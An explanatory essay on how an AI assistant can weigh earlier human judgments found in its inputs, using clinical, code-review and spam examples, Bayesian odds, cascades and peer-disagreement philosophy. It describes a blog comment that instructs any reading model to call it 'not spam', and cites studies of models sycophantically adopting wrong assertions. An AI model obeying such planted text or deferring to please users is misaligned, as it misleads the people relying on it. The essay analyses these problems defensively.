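# How much weight an AI should give to earlier human judgments in its inputs

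## What counts as an earlier judgment, and the two ways to misjudge it

AI assistants often work from material that already contains someone's conclusion, such as a clinic note with a working diagnosis or a code change with a reviewer's comments. An earlier judgment is a conclusion of this kind, which a person, or sometimes a tool, reached and wrote down before the model saw the case. The assistant has to answer the same question itself, so it must decide how much weight to give the recorded answer. If it ignores the judgment, it wastes the work of someone who may have known more, and if it simply repeats the judgment, it adds nothing.

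An invented but ordinary emergency department note describes a 26-year-old man who has had fever, headache and aching muscles for two days. His temperature is 39.1 °C and his pulse is 118. His chest is clear and his neck moves freely. His white cell count is 16,800 per microlitre of blood, well above the normal range, and most of the cells are neutrophils, which tend to multiply in bacterial infection. The physician closes the note with "likely viral, discharge". The next morning a colleague pastes the whole note into an AI assistant and asks for a diagnosis.

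Everything above the last line is a finding, something that somebody saw, heard or measured. These findings, together with general knowledge about fevers and white cells, are the model's own evidence. "Likely viral" is different because it already answers the colleague's question. It is still evidence, but indirect. The physician saw the man in person and may have heard, without writing it down, that all his flatmates had influenza that week. Or the physician may have closed the note before the white-cell count came back, and the note would still read "likely viral".

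### Findings, judgments and instructions

Few records separate findings from judgments as neatly as this one. "Known migraine" in a list of past illnesses is a judgment, though it looks like background. A clinician once listened to a description of headaches and decided what they were, and every later note may have copied that decision without anyone rechecking it. "Stable nodule" combines a finding and a judgment. The lung scan shows a small round shadow, and a radiologist has compared it with an older scan and concluded that it has not changed in a way that matters. Deleting the final line of a note therefore does not remove all the judgments from it.

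The border between observation and judgment is not perfectly sharp. "Neck moves freely" sounds like an observation, but it depends on the examiner's technique and on what the examiner would have called stiff. The question also matters, because a statement counts as an earlier judgment if it wholly or partly answers the question now before the model. A pathologist's diagnosis of "adenocarcinoma" (a cancer of gland-forming tissue) is a starting fact for an oncologist choosing a drug, but it is the conclusion under review for a second pathologist looking at the same slide.

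The main kinds turn up in most professional records, usually next to the findings behind them and some request for action:

| Source | Finding | Earlier judgment | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency note | Pulse 118, temperature 39.1 °C | "Likely viral" | "Discharge" |
| Imaging report | Nodule of 6 mm, also 6 mm two years ago | "Stable, looks benign" | "Repeat scan in a year" |
| Pathology report | Irregular glands, enlarged dark nuclei | "Adenocarcinoma" | "Send for molecular testing" |
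| Code review | The function opens a file and never closes it | "This will fail under load" | "Fix before merging" |
| A colleague's label | The text of a customer's message | "Complaint, not urgent" | "Put in the general queue" |
| Automated scanner | User input reaches a database query | "Security flaw, severity high" | "Block the release" |

These judgments vary a good deal in how well supported they are. A scanner applies the same rule every time, so its owner can count how often it is wrong. A colleague's label usually comes with no reasons. Diagnoses in notes are often provisional, and the people who write them know it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that compared patients' diagnoses on admission with those at discharge. Mismatches and partial matches were common and were associated with worse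 outcomes.

The last two columns of the table call for different responses. The assistant should weigh an instruction by whether the person giving it has authority over the assistant, and a judgment by how often that kind of source is right about that kind of case. "Discharge" was an order to the hospital's staff, so the assistant has no reason to obey it. "Likely viral" is a factual claim, which may deserve a lot of belief even though the person who wrote it has no authority over the assistant.

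Published rules for model behaviour cover authority more than reliability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, rank highest, followed by the company's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and defaults that context can change. Quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instruction inside them as information. But a user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature normally wants it to follow the project's README file and the relevant code comments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as implicit authority, which a tool's output may have when that fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects.

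One worked example in the document comes close to the problem of earlier judgments. A developer asks the model whether a comment under a blog post is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and tells any language model reading it that it is relevant and definitely not spam. The model should reply that it is spam, partly because a quoted comment has no authority to give orders. But the comment also answers the question the developer asked, and the model should give that answer no credit because the commenter wants to get past the filter. A moderator's note reading "checked, not spam" would have just as little authority but deserve much more belief. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the ranking of authority, which the company calls the chain of command, as a way to decide which instructions apply. The ranking was not designed to judge whether a moderator is more credible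 than a spammer.

Some of the advice about instructions also applies to judgments. When a model decides whether to follow instructions it finds in a tool's output, OpenAI wants it to consider where they came from. A file that belongs to the project is likely more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. An assistant that had learned only to disregard quoted material would discard the pathologist's opinion along with the malicious commands.

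### Over-deference and under-deference

The weight of an earlier judgment is how much it changes the model's answer or confidence in that answer. Probability theory determines the right weight, given how reliable the source is and how much the judgment adds to what the model already has. A model can give a judgment too much weight or too little.

Over-deference means giving an earlier judgment more weight than its reliability and independence warrant. In the emergency case, the colleague asks for a diagnosis. The assistant over-defers if it only restates the last line of the note, answering "viral illness" and recommending fluids and rest without mentioning the white-cell count.

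Under-deference is the opposite error, and it can look like rigour. Suppose a radiologist writes "stable nodule" after comparing today's scan with one from two years ago. Besides that note, the assistant has only today's measurement and the fact that the patient smokes. It reasons correctly from those two facts that the nodule could be cancer, and it recommends a needle biopsy, which can collapse a lung. But it fails to see that the word "stable" carries information from the earlier scan, which it does not have.

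Measuring only one of the errors can make a model look better than it is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions and added an assertion that contradicted the answer the model would otherwise have given. On half of the questions, the model's answer would have been wrong and the assertion was correct. When the assertion came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time, so Opus 5 seems clearly better. When the researchers attributed the same kind of assertion to a source they described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 98% for Sonnet 5 and 27% for Opus 5. Since half of the assertions were correct, Opus 5 must have rejected nearly half of the correct ones, at least.

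Sonnet 5's 98% includes nearly all the wrong answers that the trustworthy source put forward. Shapira and colleagues argue against counting each of those as a mistake. The model doesn't know the true answer, so whether it should have changed its own depends on the support it had at the time. An answer can be wrong despite good evidence, or true without any.

Suppose that physicians who write "likely viral" on notes like the one above are right in 90 cases out of 100, and that the assistant, working from the findings alone, would be right in 75. An assistant that relies on the physicians will be wrong in some of the ten cases where they were wrong. A critic who judged those cases one by one would call it gullible every time. But nothing in the notes distinguished those cases from the rest, and an assistant that stopped relying on the physicians because of such criticism would be ignoring a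 source more accurate than itself. The opposite mistake is to praise an assistant because its answer was right. An assistant that copies the last line of each note without reading the laboratory results will be right in 90 cases out of 100, but it will have ignored evidence that could have revealed some of the physicians' ten errors.

Outcomes still matter across many cases, because the only way to find out that the physicians are right 90 times in 100 is to follow up a hundred patients. But a single outcome cannot show that the weight given to their judgment in that case was wrong.

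Hindsight also affects the answer key. If a blood culture grows bacteria two days after the man goes home, his final diagnosis will be a bacterial infection, and anyone who knows this will see the white-cell count as an obvious sign. A test that marks the assistant against that final diagnosis may require it to know a culture result that nobody had yet read. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis in emergency departments, deals with this by giving the model the complete emergency workup up to the decision to admit the patient and nothing after it. The benchmark's makers also checked each diagnosis in the answer key against the evidence available at that point. A fair test of deference needs to apply the same cut-off to the earlier judgment and take into account whether its author had seen the results given to the model.

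### Anchoring and sycophancy

People often confuse anchoring and sycophancy, two habits that lead to giving earlier judgments the wrong weight. Anchoring means staying too close to a value or opinion encountered before making one's own assessment. Sycophancy, in a language model, is excessive agreement with what the user believes or seems to want. An assistant that repeats "likely viral" might be doing either, or it might just be overestimating how reliable emergency physicians are.

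A model can anchor on its own first guess as well as on someone else's. In one case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a patient was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, drugs that protect people with weak immune systems from infection. The model inferred HIV, which nobody had suggested, and then settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. But doctors also give both drugs after chemotherapy, and the more likely diagnosis was a lymphoma that had come back. A model can also anchor on a single striking result. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested models on real emergency chest-pain cases. Some failures remained even when a model had the whole record at once, and the paper attributes about 40% of these to over-diagnosis and to anchoring on heart failure, a laboratory abnormality or the wrong organ system.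 Emergency physicians, by contrast, start from the patient's history and revise their judgment as the trend becomes clear.

So anchoring can produce either error. A model that reads "likely viral" first may give that judgment too much weight, while one that has already diagnosed Kaposi sarcoma may give too little weight to a pathologist's later report of lymphoma.

Sycophancy depends on who is asking. In the emergency case, the colleague passed on a third party's recorded view and expressed none of their own. Suppose instead that the physician who wrote the note asks the assistant, "I think this is viral, what do you think?" The judgment is the same and just as reliable, but agreeing would now please the person reading the reply, which is no reason to believe the man has a virus. OpenAI says the assistant may acknowledge the user's view but should not change its stance "solely to agree with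 the user". The word "solely" matters because a physician who has examined the patient also provides evidence, and an assistant that shifts somewhat towards the physician's view for that reason is not being sycophantic. According to OpenAI's release notes, a revision of August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle the related problem of false or unsupported premises. A question that begins "given her known migraine" may well contain one.

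Models may go along with a user's mistake for some reason other than a wish to please. Shapira and colleagues told models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in another that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers towards that belief by a similar amount in both conditions. They conclude that this kind of sycophancy is mostly ordinary updating on new information, with too much weight on the user's word. If they are right, the difference between the colleague's question and the physician's is smaller for a model than it would be for a junior doctor whose boss is in the room.

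Lopez and colleagues distinguish another effect, which they call content steering, in which a clinician's diagnoses or proposed tests appear in the model's own list beyond what the model would have produced alone. This can happen even when the model is instructed to do its own analysis. It is harder to notice than flattery because the list looks like independent analysis and need not include any statement of agreement. A physician who suggested "viral illness" and sees it in the assistant's list may mistake it for a second opinion.

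## Calculating the weight a judgment deserves

Suppose the assistant reading the emergency note must choose between a viral and a bacterial infection. It sets aside the physician's last line, "likely viral", and uses the white-cell count and the other findings to estimate a 0.80 probability that the infection is bacterial. This is its own confidence, p. How far the physician's line should lower that confidence depends on how often physicians write "likely viral" about patients who have a virus, compared with patients who don't.

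Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs such revisions, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.80 gives odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1. To convert odds back to a probability, divide them by themselves plus one (4/5 = 0.80). The likelihood ratio of a judgment is how many times more probable the judgment is if its claim is true than if it is false. If physicians write "likely viral" for 70% of patients with viral infections and 30% of those with bacterial ones, the ratio is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds of an answer by this ratio if the judgment supports the answer, and divides them by it if the judgment opposes the answer. The odds of a bacterial infection therefore fall from 4 to 4/2.33, or 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63, so the assistant should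 still answer "bacterial", but with considerably less confidence.

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. The assistant starts at 1.39, and the physician's line subtracts 0.85, leaving 0.54. The line subtracts the same 0.85 wherever the assistant starts, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. An assistant that started at a probability of 0.99 would end at 0.98, so an assistant whose probability hardly changes may still have given the judgment its full weight.

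### When the answer should change

The physician in this example is right 70% of the time about both kinds of patient. For any source that is equally reliable either way, call that figure r. If the source disagrees with the model, the odds of the model's own answer become

p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

The model should switch when these odds fall below 1, which happens when p(1 − r) < r(1 − p). Multiplying out gives p − pr < r − pr, which simplifies to p < r. So the model should switch only if the source's reliability r exceeds the model's own confidence p.

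For a model that starts at p = 0.80, the numbers come out like this:

| What the model reads | Odds of its own answer | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier judgment | 4.00 | 0.80 | Stands |
| One source disagrees, r = 0.70 | 1.71 | 0.63 | Stands |
| One source disagrees, r = 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.31 | Changes |
| Two independent sources disagree, r = 0.70 each | 0.73 | 0.42 | Changes |
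| Two sources disagree, but the second copied the first | 1.71 | 0.63 | Stands |
| One source agrees, r = 0.70 | 9.33 | 0.90 | Stands |

*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing and training language models that uses the r-exceeds-p rule to determine the correct answers. A source with r = 0.75 should overturn the model's answer when p is 0.70 but not when p is 0.80, so a fixed list of trusted sources would not be enough to pass. At r = 0.50 the likelihood ratio is 1 and the source should have no effect, whatever its rank. The test cases include a senior expert with an audited accuracy of 50%, whom the model should ignore, and an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90%, whom it should usually follow. The ratio can also be below 1, as with a blog comment that insists it is "definitely not spam", because spammers write that far more often than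 ordinary readers do.

The rule depends on p being accurate. An assistant that reports 0.95 confidence in cases where it is right 75% of the time will overrule a physician with r = 0.90 when it should defer. Both p and r have to come from records of past cases.

With more than two possible answers, the rule still holds if the model spreads its remaining confidence evenly over the alternatives and the source's errors are spread evenly too. Often, though, the model has a clear runner-up. Suppose it gives 0.55 to one diagnosis, 0.40 to another and 0.05 to three more combined, and a physician who is right half the time names the runner-up. If the physician's errors are spread evenly over the four wrong diagnoses, the chance of naming the runner-up when the favourite is correct is 0.50 / 4 = 0.125. The runner-up then scores 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 and the favourite 0.55 × 0.125 = 0.07, so the model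 should switch to the runner-up even though r (0.50) is lower than p (0.55).

### Sources that err more in one direction

Many sources are more reliable when the correct answer is yes than when it is no, or the reverse. For example, an automated scanner might flag 90% of real security flaws but also 40% of harmless code. Its sensitivity, the share of real flaws it catches, is 0.9, and its specificity, the share of harmless code it clears, is 0.6. A model that has read the code estimates the probability of a flaw at 0.30, which is odds of 0.43.

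If the scanner returns "yes", the model should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which raises the probability to 0.49. If it returns "no", the ratio is 0.1/0.6, about 0.17, and the probability falls to 0.07. On the log-odds scale, the "no" has more than twice the weight of the "yes" because the scanner rarely misses a flaw but often raises false alarms.

A single accuracy figure hides this. If 30% of the scanned code has a flaw, the scanner is right 69% of the time. A model that used r = 0.69 for both verdicts would estimate the probability of a flaw at 0.49 after a "yes", which is about right, but at 0.16 after a "no", which is more than twice the correct figure. Similarly, if a physician sends home only patients who are clearly well and admits everyone else, their verdict of "nothing serious" deserves more weight than their verdict of "may be serious".

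### Judgments that rest on the same evidence

Multiplying the odds by a source's ordinary likelihood ratio is correct only if the source's errors are unrelated to the model's. The emergency physician and the assistant relied on the same temperature, pulse and chest examination. If those findings are misleading, they will probably mislead both.

The ratio should be calculated among patients whose findings resemble this patient's. Suppose a second physician only read the man's chart. Among patients with similar charts, this physician might write "viral" for 85% of those with a virus and 75% of those with a bacterial infection, because the charts look alike. The ratio is 1.13, so an assistant that assigns "bacterial" a probability of 0.80 should lower it only to 0.78. A physician who examined the patients might also write "viral" for 85% of the viral cases, but for only 30% of the bacterial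 ones, having seen how ill some of them looked. That ratio is 2.83, so the assistant should lower its probability to 0.59. The chart reader's judgment still adds some information, because a skilled reader may notice something the assistant overlooked.

Copying is the extreme case. A physician who repeats a colleague's conclusion without looking at the patient would have written the same words whether they were true or false, so the ratio for the second opinion is 1. This is why the second dissenter in the table, who copied the first, has no effect. If ten later notes copied "known migraine" from the first note, the model has one judgment to weigh. The model would also count an opinion twice if it adjusted p for an opinion that had already influenced p.

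With r at 0.70 for each physician's own judgment, if the second physician adopts the first one's view half the time and judges independently otherwise, the second "viral" has a ratio of 0.85/0.65, about 1.31. An assistant that starts at 0.80 then ends at 0.57, between the 0.42 for independent dissenters and the 0.63 for a pure copy.

### Chains of people who follow each other

People can also repeat each other's judgments without being lazy. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that another journal rejected it has a reason to lean towards rejection, and a third referee who learns of two rejections has a stronger one. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow the people before them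 regardless of their own information.

In their basic model, people stand in a line and each decides whether to adopt something. Each person has one private clue and sees what the earlier people chose, but not their clues. Everyone's clue has the same probability of being right. The first person follows their clue. The second person makes the same choice if their own clue agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the evidence is then balanced. A third person who sees two matching choices should copy them even against a contrary clue, because together they outweigh it. Everyone after that is in the same position and also copies, so the later choices add no information.

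If clues are right 70% of the time, the first two choices in the line have a likelihood ratio of about 3.05 when they match. Twenty matching choices have the same ratio, while twenty independent judgments that agreed would have a ratio of about 23 million. If an assistant is 80% confident in its answer and finds that twenty people in such a line all chose the other one, it should therefore lower its confidence to 57%. The figure is the same as for the half-copying physician because tossing a coin when the clues conflict amounts to copying half the time.

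The line often settles on the wrong choice. When clues are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate an 81% chance of ending in the correct cascade, however many people join. But wrong cascades are fragile. One new piece of public evidence can make people use their own clues again, even if it is slightly weaker than a single person's clue. If ten such pieces come out on average per thousand people, the chance of ending up right rises to 98%. Someone late in the line with better information than the others can also break a cascade.

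Medical records differ from this model because clinicians often write down their reasons and sometimes examine the patient again. This matters because if people in the line could see the earlier clues as well as the choices, evidence would keep accumulating, and a long enough run of contrary clues would reverse a mistake. When eight notes in a row list "migraine" but only the first describes an examination, the assistant has little more than one clinician's evidence, and one new scan may reasonably outweigh all eight.

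### Changing the plan without changing the answer

An assistant's recommendation should depend on costs as well as probabilities. After the scanner's "yes", the probability of a flaw is 0.49, so the code is slightly more likely to be harmless than flawed, but that isn't enough to justify releasing it. If shipping a real flaw would cost twenty times as much as having an engineer check the code, the check is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flaw is above 1/20, or 0.05. The probability is 0.07 even after the scanner's "no", so an engineer should check the code in either case.

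An earlier judgment can matter a lot without changing the answer. Suppose the assistant thinks an infection is viral with p = 0.80, and a nurse with r = 0.70 has written "looks septic to me", meaning a dangerous reaction to what is probably a bacterial infection. The assistant should still answer "viral", but the probability of that falls to 0.63, and the probability of the dangerous alternative rises from 0.20 to 0.37, which could well justify blood cultures and a night under observation. A riskier test needs a higher probability to justify it, so the word "stable" in a radiologist's report may be enough to rule out a needle biopsy but not a repeat scan.

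### Equal weight or total evidence

The calculation does not specify what may count towards p when someone equally able, with the same evidence, reaches the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call two people in this position epistemic peers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers as a group began to work on disagreement in detail only in this century.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should consider a peer as likely to be right as you are. This equal weight view matches the calculation when r equals p and the odds come to 1. Elga imagines you watching a long series of horse races with a friend you consider an equally good judge of the finishes. If you are 70% confident that you were right each time you disagree, then after enough disagreements you will be almost certain that you have the better record, without ever learning the official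 results. Elga calls this absurd, and it would be just as absurd if you really had judged the races better.

Elga, who defends the equal weight view, holds that your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have assigned beforehand, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances may include how confident each person was and how much coffee each had drunk, but not the reasoning that led you to your answer. This rule also covers advisers who are better or worse than you. It answers the worry that equal weight asks too much, which seems to arise in an example from the philosopher David Christensen, another defender of the view. You and a friend work out a modest dinner bill, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. Surely you needn't treat the two answers as equally likely. Elga's rule agrees, because your friend's answer strikes you as insane,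 and before doing the sum you would have expected to be right in most disagreements like that.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view gives the evidence no role once both opinions are known. Suppose the evidence makes a hypothesis unlikely. You correctly give it a probability of 0.2, while I misread the evidence and give it 0.8. If we split the difference, we both go to 0.5, and you have to move as far as I do even though only I made a mistake. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3 and we both misread it, at 0.7 and 0.9. Then we settle on 0.8, and the equal weight view counts our confidence as reasonable. Kelly compares opinions to litmus paper. A forecaster's belief that it will rain is evidence of rain for the same reason that a red strip is evidence of acid, because both are reliable signs, so it makes no sense to count only opinions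 and ignore evidence like the strip.

On Kelly's total evidence view, both the original evidence and the opinions of peers count. One colleague's mistaken judgment should not cancel out a mathematician's valid proof, but the mathematician should become less certain of it as more colleagues independently call it unsound. If enough do, their opinions outweigh the original evidence.

People who have misread the evidence usually feel just as sure as people who have read it correctly, which is a problem for Kelly's view. Kelly accepts that nobody can tell perfectly whether they reasoned well, but holds that people can tell to some extent. For an AI assistant, this can partly be measured. If the assistant is right 95% of the time when it reports 0.95 and 55% of the time when it reports 0.55, its confidence already reflects some awareness of how well it reasoned. Elga counts confidence as one of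 the circumstances, so the two views give much the same result for such an assistant. If an assistant's reported confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it can rely only on its average record and should treat a source with an equal record as a peer.

### Letting the expert's verdict replace one's own reasons

When someone is clearly a better judge, some philosophers recommend going beyond giving that person's judgment heavy weight, to what they call preemption. Linda Zagzebski developed this view by extending Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to belief. On her account, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and does not simply add to them, as quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of her book *Epistemic Authority*.

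Raz's argument for always deferring to a more reliable authority is based on track records. If an authority is right more often than I am, and I sometimes let my own view win, I keep my higher rate of error in those cases. I can match the authority's record only by following it every time. Suppose physicians are right in 90 cases out of 100 and an AI assistant is right in 75. If the assistant is equally unsure about every patient, so that its probability of being right, p, is always 0.75, Raz is correct, and the rule of deferring when the physicians' reliability, r, exceeds p gives the same answers.

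But confidence usually varies. Suppose that among 200 patients the assistant has a confidence of 0.95 in 100 cases and 0.55 in the other 100, and that it is right exactly that often. Suppose also that the physicians are right 90% of the time in both groups, whether or not the assistant is right. Always following the physicians gives 180 correct answers. Following them only when the assistant's confidence is 0.55 gives 95 + 90 = 185. A defender of preemption can fairly answer that the physicians were never more reliable than the assistant on the first 100 patients, but then the assistant has to consult its own reasons to know whom to defer to.

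*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, a 2015 article, argues against preemption, which means replacing all of one's earlier reasons with the bare fact of the authority's belief. It argues that preemption is especially hard to accept when the person and the authority already agree. The calculation supports this objection when the evidence is independent, since a model at 0.80 should rise to 0.90 when an agreeing source is at 0.70, which is higher than either alone.

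Another objection concerns a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. If the physician's word replaces all the patient's reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds for refusing. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption by limiting it to reasons that belong to the expert's field, which leaves the patient free to use others. Grundmann also warns against rejecting a verdict just because it seems outrageous. True claims can seem outrageous too. For example, most people don't believe that a rope around the equator would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground if it were lengthened by 12 metres. Bayes' rule needs no special exception for the pills. If the chance that such a dose is right is one in a million and the physician's word has a likelihood ratio of 100, the chance rises to only about one in 10,000.

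Preemption also works poorly when the expert lacked a piece of evidence, as the emergency physician may have lacked the white-cell count. If you trust an adviser's judgment completely but have information the adviser lacks, Elga proposes believing what the adviser would believe on learning it. For example, if you have secretly seeded the clouds, you should ask what chance of rain the weather forecaster would give for seeded clouds, rather than adopt the forecast of 5%. The assistant should likewise ask what the physician would have written had they known the count. The same dispute has arisen about people who defer to AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for the total evidence view, on which users should add an AI system's output to their own reasons.

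### Averaging probabilities

Statisticians have mostly studied experts who each state a probability. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed ways to combine these probabilities. A linear pool takes their weighted average. When there are two possible answers, a logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the log-odds. If the assistant puts the probability of a bacterial infection at 0.80 and the physician puts it at 0.30, equal weights produce 0.55 in the linear pool and 0.57 in the logarithmic pool. The gap widens when someone is nearly certain. With equal weights, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.01 produce 0.26 in the linear pool and 0.09 in the logarithmic pool.

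The best reason for linear pooling is that no single expert can dictate the result, whereas in a logarithmic pool one expert who says 0 forces the result to 0 whatever the others think. The advantage of logarithmic pooling is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose a laboratory result is three times as probable with a bacterial infection as with a viral one. If the assistant and the physician pool their 0.80 and 0.30 linearly and then apply the result, they get 0.79, but if each applies it before pooling, they get 0.74. The logarithmic pool gives 0.80 in either order. The risk of one expert forcing the result is less of a problem if nobody may state a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is a sensible rule for diagnoses anyway.

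Neither average increases confidence when experts agree, so two opinions of 0.80 give 0.80. If the experts started from even odds and used separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* contrasts the linear pool with a "supra-Bayesian" procedure, in which the decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data and applies Bayes' rule to them. Averaging makes sense when two people drew the same conclusion from the same chart, and multiplying the odds makes sense when they had separate evidence. Most pairs of clinicians share some of their evidence but not all of it. A logarithmic pool can allow for this if its weights add up to more than 1. With a total weight of 1.5, the two opinions of 0.80 give 0.89.

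A clinical note rarely includes a probability to average. "Likely viral" might mean 60% to one physician and 95% to another, so the assistant needs to know how often patients whose notes contained those words turned out to have a virus.

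## Estimating what a recorded judgment adds

A physician's note that ends "likely viral" rarely includes the physician's track record or everything the physician saw and heard. A hospital can learn about both from old cases. To measure reliability, it follows up the physician's past patients and counts the right and wrong diagnoses. To find out whether the physician knew things that the record omits, it compares patients with similar records and checks whether the physician's diagnoses still predicted which of them were sick.

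### Combining an error table with a model's probabilities

An error table, or confusion matrix, lists how often a person gives each possible verdict for each true answer. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives a method for combining such a table with the output of an image classifier. The method suits clinical notes because it needs only a label from the person, not a statement of confidence.

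Suppose an assistant is considering three explanations for a fever, and the physician has written "viral". Invented past cases show how often this physician writes "viral" for each kind of patient. The assistant multiplies those rates by its own probabilities and divides each product by their total, so that the results add up to 1:

| True cause | Physician writes "viral" | Assistant's probability | Product | Combined probability |
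|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | 85% | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.50 |
| Bacteria | 30% | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| No infection | 50% | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.20 |

This is Bayes' rule for more than two answers. If m_j is the assistant's probability for cause j, and φ_j is the rate at which the physician writes "viral" when j is the cause, the combined probability of cause j is φ_j × m_j divided by the sum of φ_k × m_k over all causes k. Here the note changes the assistant's answer from "bacteria" to "virus", but the probability of no infection stays at 0.20 because this physician often writes "viral" when the fever isn't caused by an infection.

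The model's probabilities need calibrating before the multiplication, since neural networks tend to be overconfident. Kerrigan and colleagues rescale them with one number, fitted to cases with known answers. For one photograph of a bear, this lowered the classifier's probability of "bear" from 0.86 to 0.78. Combining that with a person's label of "dog" lowered it to 0.74.

Kerrigan and colleagues also varied a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. When the classifier was too confident, the combined predictions had nearly the same errors as the classifier alone. When it was too hesitant, their error rate moved towards the person's. So a model can defer too much or too little to a person even with a perfect table of that person's mistakes.

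On one set of photographs, people mislabelled 4.6% and the classifier 6.1%, but the combination mislabelled only 2.9%. On a set of distorted photographs, the figures were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. Ten labelled examples were enough for the combination to beat both the person and the classifier, even though a table for ten categories has a hundred entries. The method starts with a plausible guess for the table, which assumes that most answers are right, and adjusts it using the examples. With only ten examples, the result must depend mostly on that guess, so a physician with unusual habits would need a longer record.

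The multiplication also assumes independent errors. Kerrigan and colleagues found only a weak relation between the person's errors and the model's, but they tested just image labelling. A later method avoids the assumption by learning the weight from past cases. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) uses logistic regression to predict whether a chest X-ray shows a given condition from the model's log-odds, the radiologist's yes or no, and the product of the two. The coefficient on the radiologist's verdict is its weight, and the product lets that weight vary with the model's confidence. The fitted weight shrinks if the radiologist mostly repeats what the model already has.

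### Testing for knowledge outside the record

Comparing a physician's accuracy with an algorithm's is a poor way to find out whether the physician has information that the algorithm lacks. A physician may learn from a conversation that a bleeding patient takes blood thinners, and still be less accurate overall because of careless mistakes in other cases. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that doesn't depend on which is more accurate.

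The test pairs past cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair, a coin flip decides whether to swap the two expert predictions, leaving the outcomes in place. The errors in the shuffled data are then counted, and the swapping and counting are repeated, say a thousand times. If the experts used only the recorded data, swapping predictions between identical cases should make no difference on average. If the real predictions beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the experts must have had some other information about the outcomes. The share of shuffled sets that do as well as the real one is the p-value, the probability of doing this well by luck.

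Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The standard algorithm for such patients is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine items such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, and in hindsight 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the physicians.

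The physicians nevertheless had information that the nine items lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on those items, swapping the two decisions could change their accuracy only when one patient was admitted, the other was sent home, and just one of them had a bad outcome. In 42 of the 44 such pairs, the physicians had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split (p < 0.001).

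Most of this information seems to come from decisions to discharge. Physicians admitted 99% of patients who had bad outcomes but also 76% of those who didn't, so a decision to admit multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by only 1.3, while a decision to discharge divides them by roughly 24.

These figures may make the physicians' judgment look better than it was. A bad outcome meant an urgent procedure in hospital, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. If two patients were bleeding equally and both would have recovered unaided, the one who was admitted could still have had a procedure, which would make the decision to admit look right. Alur and colleagues think the problem is small, because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and the data include readmissions.

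An AI assistant that reads whole notes will rarely see two identical inputs, but the same test works if the hospital pairs cases that the assistant gave the same probability before seeing the physician's verdict. If swapping verdicts within those pairs increases the errors, the verdicts add something to the assistant's answer. The physician might have had private information or just read the same facts better, but the difference doesn't matter for setting the weight.

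A person's judgment can add a lot simply because they read the same evidence better. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compares eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting collapsed lung tissue on 500 chest X-rays. Both groups had only the images, and overall they were about equally accurate. On 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, all eight algorithms reported collapsed tissue. Among these, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients without the condition and recognised 84% of those with it. However, the correct answers were set by a majority vote of five other radiologists, so they may reflect some habits common to the profession.

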